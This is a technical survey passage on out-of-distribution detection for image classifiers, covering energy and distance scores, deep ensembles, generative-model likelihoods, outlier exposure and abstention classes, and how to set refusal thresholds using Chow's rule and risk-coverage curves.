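In the table, this is 6 − 6.02 for the first image and 2 − 2.02 for the second, or −0.02 for both. Familiar images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. The two images' energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

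When one class's logit is much higher than the rest, energy is almost exactly the maximum logit with its sign reversed. The two differ more when several classes have high logits, because each of them lowers the energy further. In the earlier example, the maximum logit is 5 for both pictures, but the energy is −5.31 for the dog and −5.04 for the unfamiliar picture, so the dog scores as slightly more familiar.

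Liu and colleagues argue that energy is better grounded than MSP because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, and training lowers it on familiar data. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for the logits (6, 2, 1) and (2, −2, −3) and does not directly encourage larger logits overall for familiar images. Networks often produce them anyway, but this tendency can fail. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of MSP cut the average miss rate over six unfamiliar datasets from 51% to 33%. However, energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on two of the six, including close-up photographs of textures, where it scored 85.2% compared with 88.5% for MSP.

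### Distances between features

The last layer keeps only what helps to choose a label, so the features may contain signs of unfamiliarity that the logits have lost. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features f(x) are from the nearest class average:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

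Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary less.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that is 10 units from the class average on the first feature alone gets a score of 10²/10² = 1. An image that is 5 units away on the second feature alone gets 5²/1² = 25. The second image is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but it is much more unusual.

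To justify the formula, Lee and colleagues note that if the features of every class had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the best classifier would have the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, but the first claim does not imply the second. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they were not Gaussian.

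The basic distance also accounted for only part of the method's success. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and house numbers as unfamiliar, it detected 55% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 32% for MSP and 87% for ODIN. Shifting the image slightly, much as ODIN does, raised the distance method's detection rate to 92%, and then combining distances from several layers of the network raised it to 96%.

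Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and compare each image with the individual training images. They first scale every feature vector to length 1, z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖. The score is then the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

An image is suspicious if few training images have similar features. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training image (k = 50), so one or two odd training images nearby are not enough to make an input look familiar. They also scaled each image's features to the same total length, which keeps only their direction. Without this scaling, the method worked poorly on an ordinary classifier.

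For CIFAR-10, the system must store 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes, and search them for every input. Sun and colleagues note that fast approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images. Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which still uses this score, computes the same distance for each reference image and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those distances exceeds it.

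Which of these scores works best depends heavily on what the unfamiliar images look like. On one CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues tested, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of scenes from Places365. Energy missed 54% of the house numbers and 43% of the scenes, and nearest neighbours missed 28% and 48%. Someone who had tested only on house numbers would have chosen the Mahalanobis distance, which was by far the worst of the three on scenes.

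### Disagreement among several networks

A different approach is to train several networks on the same data and see where they disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start each network from different random weights, show it the training examples in a different order, and average the predicted probabilities:

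p(y | x) = (p_1(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)) / M

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of M = 5 networks. The training data push the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but have less influence on their answers to unfamiliar ones. Suppose three of five cat-dog networks label an airplane "cat" with 95% confidence, and the other two label it "dog" with the same confidence. Each network has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.95, but the average probability of "cat" is only 0.59.

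The system can use the top averaged probability as its score, or the entropy of the average, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. A direct measure of disagreement is also possible. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up how far each network's prediction is from the average:

disagreement = KL(p_1 ‖ p) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Summing the divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction distinguishes five networks that all split their probability between two breeds of dog from five that each give one of those breeds a high probability, but not all the same one. The average prediction could be the same in both cases.

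Five networks take about five times as much computation and memory as one, but they make better predictions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, and only to 18.7% with ten.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, which were unfamiliar classes. The averaged predictions became less certain as the researchers added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Disagreement between networks can't reveal an unfamiliar input that they all assign to the same familiar class.

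### The likelihood of a generative model

All of these scores depend on classifiers, which learn to tell the classes apart. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the images, and many such models can compute a probability density p(x) for a new image. The obvious rule is to refuse any image with a low density. Many researchers had expected generative models to avoid the misplaced confidence of classifiers.

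Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and got the opposite result. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and then computed densities for photographs of house numbers. They reported these in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

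A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, so it was not specific to Glow. The problem occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result using the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is especially common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

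Density can be misleading even if the model is perfect. If 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the density is highest where every number is zero, yet a random sample will practically never be near that point. Nearly all samples lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), where the density at each point is lower but there is vastly more volume. Similarly, a plain grey image could have a very high density under a model of photographs and still look like none of them.

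*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data. Under this test, a likelihood can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. The test worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

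Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived, not just particular formulas. A classifier's logits measure how unsure it is about which of its labels to choose, and distances between features measure whether an input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and a better formula can't supply information that the network never learned.

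Scores based on logits can flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar and miss inputs that are unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier has low confidence in any single label. These images are familiar, since they come from the same source as the training data, but the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 60%.

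Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly the same as on trucks. Larger networks had similar trouble with photographs of striped textures, on which all the logit scores performed close to chance. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average miss rate of 66.5% across three unfamiliar datasets and 14 networks trained or pre-trained on large image collections.

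A network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified 95% of them correctly. With dogs as the unfamiliar class, the Mahalanobis distance computed on the network's features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had only needed to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and fur or four legs would be enough for that. Dogs have both, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

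Li and colleagues tested how much of this failure a better score could fix by giving a detector information that it would never have in practice. They labelled images as familiar or unfamiliar, then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features that ImageNet-trained networks produced for those images. They tested it on other images from the same two sources. The oracle still confused many images when the unfamiliar classes were similar to those in ImageNet. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. A more flexible classifier than this linear one might reduce the error, but a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to.

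A further experiment showed that the Mahalanobis distance also fails to use some of the information in the features. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For two of the networks, it brought the AUROC nearly as close to the oracle's as a better distance could.

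This is a diagnosis and not a usable method, because choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that helped most with new ImageNet-like classes also made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so an engineer can't tell which features to ignore without knowing what kinds of images will turn up.

The covariance matrix is an example. Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, which turns the Mahalanobis distance back into ordinary distance. With each step, the model described the familiar features less accurately but detected the new classes better.

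They see the same conflict in generative models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks numbers by how close they are to 0, which works out to an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and gets 92.1%. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would get just 7.9%, while the perfect model would still get 85.5%. The example does show that better density estimates need not improve detection, but it also shows why someone who doesn't know what to expect might still prefer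 the accurate model.

Li and colleagues also doubt that typicality solves the problem, because the result depends on which property should be typical. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 numbers, the all-zero point is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its numbers is zero, which is normal for a sample. The data do not determine which property matters, so someone has to choose.

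Their objection to ensembles is less convincing. They argue that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it should disappear as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain. In their experiment, a last layer that represented this kind of uncertainty did get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs with more data, but they varied only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Whole networks can agree on every familiar image and still differ on airplanes, because no amount of cat and dog photographs determines what a network should output for an airplane. The example of the letter "I" is a better objection, since those networks had plenty of room to disagree but still agreed.

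### When predicting errors is enough

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a user may not care where an input came from. If the aim is to catch wrong predictions, as Guérin and colleagues propose, uncertainty about the label is directly relevant. MSP detects wrong predictions fairly well on familiar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate correct predictions from mistakes and measured AUROCs of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10, 87% for CIFAR-100 and 82% for film reviews.

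This reply answers part of the criticism. When a photograph contains several objects, a person may well want to check the label, and a detector that rejects the photograph is wrong only if the goal is to find unfamiliar images. The same applies to one of the language tests that Li and colleagues report. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit scores failed to flag about 95% of these pairs as unfamiliar. But the pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting them is harmful only where the model answers incorrectly.

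The reply does not help with the dogs that the network confidently labelled as trucks. A dog labelled as a truck is both an error and an unfamiliar input, so the score should flag it under either goal, but it doesn't. The same is true of any new class that shares the features the network uses to tell its known classes apart. A score that predicts errors well on familiar data may therefore still miss errors on new classes, and its usefulness depends on how common those classes are.

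Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested both kinds of error together by mixing digits with letters and counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. They measured accuracy only on inputs where confidence exceeded a threshold. This accuracy is close to what a user would experience. The comparison method, which runs one network several times with random units switched off, was often wrong even at high confidence. The ensemble was much more reliable. Its advantage did not depend on whether the ensemble had detected that the letters were unfamiliar or was merely uncertain which digit they resembled.

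Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against relying on a narrow classifier to detect new classes. The network that confused dogs with cats was not trained to tell them apart, but a detector can use features from another network that was. In their tests, larger models with broader pre-training usually detected new classes better. Even with the largest model, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error was above 5% on classes close to those in ImageNet, and the practical scores did worse. Some of the best results came from models whose pre-training had included the supposedly unfamiliar images.

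## Training a model to refuse

A detection score can use only the features that a network has learned, but developers can change the training. They mix in pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes, called outliers, and teach the network to refuse them. Outliers take little work to prepare because nobody has to sort them into classes. Developers hope that a network that learns to refuse one collection of unrelated pictures will also refuse others it has never seen.

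### Two loss functions

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y of image x. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), adds a term for each outlier x′:

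loss = −log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) · (log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))]

The term in square brackets is smallest when the model assigns the outlier the same probability, 1/K, for each of the K classes. The weight λ determines how much this term counts compared with ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, after checking on a separate set of outliers. The detection score can still be MSP, which should now be low on unfamiliar inputs.

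Thulasidasan and colleagues instead give the network one more output, an abstention class, and label every outlier K + 1:

loss = −log p_y(x) − log p_(K+1)(x′)

The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy with an extra class for abstention. The system refuses an input when the probability of that class reaches a threshold. There is no λ to tune, although the number of outliers in the training set probably has a similar effect.

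Consider one training step for a ten-class classifier such as one for CIFAR-10. The step uses a photograph of a dog, which is familiar, and one of a bridge, which is an outlier that the network currently takes for a ship. It moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. For the bridge, this gives:

| Output | Probability, outlier exposure | Push on the logit | Probability, abstention class | Push on the logit |
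|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.91 | −0.81 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Each of the nine other classes | 0.01 | +0.09 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Abstain | none | none | 0.01 | +0.99 |

Outlier exposure multiplies its pushes by λ, so at λ = 0.5 they are −0.405 on the "ship" logit and +0.045 on each of the other nine, and they continue until all ten are equal. The abstention recipe lowers all ten and raises the new "abstain" logit. Both recipes give the dog photograph the same target, a probability of 1 for "dog". With an abstention class, training on that photograph also lowers the "abstain" logit, which stops the network from abstaining on everything.

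The recipes can treat an ambiguous picture differently. If a blurry animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.5, and a system that relies on MSP may well refuse it. The abstention class can still have a probability near zero, because the picture clearly shows one of the known animals. An abstention class can therefore separate uncertainty about which known class fits from evidence that none of them does. Li and colleagues criticise logit-based scores for confusing the two. Someone who wants to catch errors may still prefer to refuse the blurry animal.

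### The 2021 experiment

Outlier exposure worked well in its first tests. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. FPR95 (here the share of familiar images wrongly refused) fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on average. Outlier exposure also helped the generative models that assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they trained on, raising one such model's AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%.

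Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class as an alternative to outlier exposure and found it less competitive. Thulasidasan and colleagues disagreed. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images in the reject class, and tested them on five kinds of outlier: house numbers (SVHN), two sets of scenes (LSUN and Places365), varied objects (Tiny ImageNet), and random Gaussian noise. They compared their method with outlier exposure on four of these.

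| Familiar | Unfamiliar | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, abstention class | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 4.8% | 2.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 12.1% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 17.3% | 0.2% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 42.9% | 40.5% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
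| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 57.5% | 9.3% | 83.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 49.8% | 23.4% | 86.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 13.3% | 95.7% | 90.0% |

The abstention class did much better on scenes. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was lower for house numbers and noise, but neither difference is clear because results varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 6.3 points for house numbers and 11.8 for noise. That much variation is also a problem for a developer who trains one network and relies on it.

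Thulasidasan and colleagues took the outlier exposure figures from the 2018 paper instead of running the method themselves. The 2018 networks were fine-tuned with outliers for only ten epochs (passes through the data), and Hendrycks and colleagues noted that training with outliers from the start could work better. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in training rather than the extra class.

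The abstention class also beat an ensemble of five networks. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Places365 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 93.4%, compared with 82.7% for the ensemble. But the ensemble was trained without outliers, so the difference mostly shows the value of the extra data.

Results on text were mixed. For a film-review classifier that used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the abstention class raised AUROC from 92.7% to 99.7% on restaurant reviews but lowered it from 88.3% to 70.7% on image captions.

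### When the training outliers resemble the test

The network may have learned to recognise the kinds of pictures in its outlier set rather than unfamiliarity in general, which could explain the uneven gains on CIFAR-100. Tiny Images consists of natural photographs from the web, so it probably contains many scenes like those in LSUN and Places365, but few house numbers and no pure noise.

Li and colleagues tested this with a small example. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an "unseen" class, and then showed it the other CIFAR-100 classes. It put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the "unseen" class. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

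This is a severe test because two classes are a very narrow sample of everything else in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outliers matters a great deal. When they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the area under its precision-recall curve was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 varied pictures from Tiny Images worked nearly as well as the full collection.

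There is also evidence that the outliers used in training need not resemble those in the test. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at refusing emojis, and its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. This was an easy case, though. House numbers look unlike most other pictures, and the AUROC was already 96.4% without outliers in training.

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark allows a more controlled comparison. In its first version, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test, which Zhang and colleagues say made detection a trivial classification problem. For v1.5, they built outlier sets from ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test, using 597 classes for the CIFAR classifiers and 800 for ImageNet-200, a classifier of 200 other ImageNet classes. They report separate results for images that closely resemble the familiar ones (near-OOD)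 and images that are plainly different (far-OOD).

| Familiar dataset | Near-OOD AUROC, MSP | Near-OOD AUROC, outlier exposure | Far-OOD AUROC, MSP | Far-OOD AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure did better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, although near-OOD images are normally harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that one of the near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet, is similar to the training outliers. Both come from ImageNet, so their images look alike even though they share no classes. On far-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score, which uses no outliers, reached 82.4% on CIFAR-100 and 93.2% on ImageNet-200, higher than outlier exposure on both.

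The objection is partly right. Training with outliers carries over to new classes, often with large gains, but the gains are much more dependable for pictures like those in the outlier set.

### The cost in accuracy

Training a network to give low confidence on outliers may also lower its confidence on familiar inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary test images seems small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200.

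The loss of accuracy is larger when familiar classes look different. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested both on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10%. They attribute this to teaching the network to be uncertain over such a wide range of inputs. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the detector overfits to superficial differences between datasets. If a network learns to tell outliers from CIFAR-10 images partly by their style, it can mistake a dog photographed in another style for an outlier.

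Training a model to refuse works against the first half of the aim in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), good performance in new conditions. A wrong label does less harm if the model's confidence is low enough for the system to refuse the input. But the system then gives no answer on an input that a standard network would have classified correctly.

### Newer comparisons and variants

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared the abstention class with outlier exposure using the same network, the same outliers and the OpenOOD v1.5 tests. The large gaps of 2021 mostly disappeared. The abstention class matched or beat outlier exposure on AUROC in five of six comparisons, but its lead never exceeded 2.3 points. Its accuracy was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and slightly higher on ImageNet-200. This suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from differences in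 data and training.

Wan and colleagues object to uniform targets. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat or a dog, but outlier exposure teaches a network with those three classes to give each the same probability. Their method divides the network's own logits by a learned temperature and uses the resulting probabilities as targets. If the logits for truck, cat and dog are 4, 1 and 1, the network gives truck a probability of 91%. At a temperature of 4, the target is 51% for truck and 24% for each animal, which is less confident but still reflects the resemblance. On CIFAR-100, this raised far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 86.0% and left near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD AUROC rose from 88.2% to 89.2%, still below the 90.1% of plain MSP.

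Another variant changes the features as well as the outputs. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn two small sets of directions in feature space, one that captures how familiar images vary and one that captures how outliers vary. The detector rebuilds a new image's features from each set and compares the errors:

score = error with the outlier directions − error with the familiar directions

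A low score means that the outlier directions describe the image relatively well, so the system should refuse it. These directions provide a rough numerator for the ratio that Li and colleagues say detection needs. But they describe only the outliers used in training, so detection still depends on how closely new outliers resemble those.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested these methods outside the standard benchmarks by training classifiers to recognise healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with only 1,600 varied ImageNet-style pictures as outliers. One method, energy fine-tuning, trains the network to give familiar images an energy below one limit and outliers an energy above another.

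| Method | AUROC on cars | AUROC on textures | AUROC on flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Without outliers, the classifier was more confident on flowers than on leaves. Shah leaves the extra-class method out of the ranking and treats it as an upper bound, arguing that it assumes a known, labelled set of unfamiliar inputs. But it used the same 1,600 pictures as the other two methods, none of them from the test sets. A better reason for caution is that Shah retrained the extra-class network from general ImageNet weights but only lightly fine-tuned the one with outlier exposure. The test also included no leaves from other crops, which a farmer might well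 photograph and which would be much harder than cars or flowers to tell from apple leaves.

### Synthetic outliers

Developers can also generate outliers instead of collecting them. The simplest way is to add noise to familiar images, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. They also tested an earlier method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier to produce pictures near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, this method raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

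Later methods try to place outliers closer to the familiar data. MixOE blends a familiar image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, as *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes:

x_mix = a · x_familiar + (1 − a) · x_outlier

The network then learns to be less confident on the blend. VOS needs no outside pictures, because it estimates how each class's features are distributed and samples unlikely ones as outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) also makes its outliers from the network's own features, partly because outside collections may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD inputs. DREAM-OOD uses an image generator to make realistic outlier pictures.

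Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on OpenOOD v1.5 and found modest gains. On CIFAR-100, VOS raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.8% to 81.3%, about as much as real outliers did, but near-OOD AUROC only from 80.3% to 80.9%. MixOE did about the same on near-OOD images and slightly worse than MSP on far-OOD ones.

Synthetic outliers can also land on top of familiar data, so that the network learns to refuse inputs it should accept. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, reduce the weight of an outlier according to how common familiar data are at the same point:

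w(x) = 1 − f_in(x) / max(f_in(x), f_out(x))

Here f_in and f_out are the densities of familiar data and synthetic outliers. If outliers are four times as dense as familiar data at some point, an outlier there has a weight of 0.75. If familiar data are at least as dense, the weight is zero. On simulated data about particles in the air, a detector trained this way had much better-calibrated confidence than one trained without outliers, and only slightly lower AUROC. The method depends on good density estimates, which are hard to get for images.

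### Choosing outliers without leakage

An outlier set must exclude both familiar inputs and the inputs in the test. CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images before training. Otherwise, the loss could treat the same picture as both a dog and an outlier. Leakage from the test is worse for the evaluation, because it makes a detector look better than it is. Removing shared classes, as Zhang and colleagues did, still leaves pictures from the same source in both the outlier set and the test. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its time-series benchmark. A detector tested on near-OOD data may train only on far-OOD data, and vice versa.

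Outliers should also not be too easy to recognize. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got clearly better detection after making the outliers look more like the familiar text, since the network could no longer rely on trivial formatting differences. But concentrating on hard outliers made detection of plain noise slightly worse, so a good collection needs both easy and hard ones.

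Such a collection isn't always available. Zhang and colleagues provided no training outliers for the full 1,000-class ImageNet because it was hard to find pictures that did not overlap with the test. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. A factory can easily record healthy machines, but faults are rare, and the few it records may sound little like the next one.

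## Choosing the threshold for refusing

Even with a good detector, a factory has to decide how unusual a machine must sound before someone stops it. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors and refusals do, how common unfamiliar inputs are, and what data the developer has to check it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, because a person then has to look at the case. If the classifier's top class has a probability p of being correct, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which is the same as

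p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the system should abstain whenever the top probability is below 0.9. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem for character recognition. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-class classifier should never abstain, because its top probability cannot fall below 0.5.

A prediction on an input at the threshold has probability c of being wrong. At c = 0.1, refusing another 1,000 borderline inputs therefore prevents about 100 errors, but at c = 0.01 it prevents only about 10. Preventing each further error takes more refusals as c falls. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits Chow with the general result that the slope of the curve of errors against refusals equals c.

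The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a network is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, it will answer those inputs at an average cost of 0.2, twice the cost of abstaining. The cat-dog classifier that labels an airplane "cat" with 95% confidence also passes the 0.9 cut-off, though it has no chance of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) in effect argues that a system only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

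Recalibrating the network may not solve the problem. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes classifiers that detect pneumonia in images of children. Adjusting their softmax temperature on validation data reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the test set only from 17.2 to 16.9 points, and the gap widened in 9 of 26 runs.

It is also hard to say how many needless refusals are as bad as one mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They prefer to let the user choose an acceptable error rate and have the classifier refuse as few inputs as that rate allows.

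### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is one that can abstain from answering. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those answers. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage.

The table ranks ten predictions by confidence. Each row gives the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it.

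| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.96 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.78 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

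If the highest tolerable risk is 15%, the best threshold is 0.78, which gives 70% coverage. A slightly stricter threshold would increase the risk, because it would refuse correct predictions and keep the error made at 0.96 confidence. No threshold achieves 80% coverage with a 15% risk. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) tries to meet both coverage and risk targets by letting the system answer with a set of possible labels, kept as small as possible.

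### Comparing whole curves

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend comparing methods by the area under this curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and for the ten predictions it is 18.7%. They object to using AUROC because it ignores how many errors the classifier makes. A method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC if the extra errors are easy to spot.

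In their CIFAR-100 results, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, separated errors from right answers better than MSP averaged over many runs with random units switched off. But the training for the averaged MSP method made the classifier more accurate. That method's AURC was 6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet, so it would let through fewer errors overall.

Jaeger and colleagues tested many scores on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the simple softmax scores across the whole range. Scores designed for OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes were clearly different from the familiar ones.

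They also found that rounding affects any threshold on MSP. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so no threshold can separate the predictions tied at 1. For one large network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 86% to 95%.

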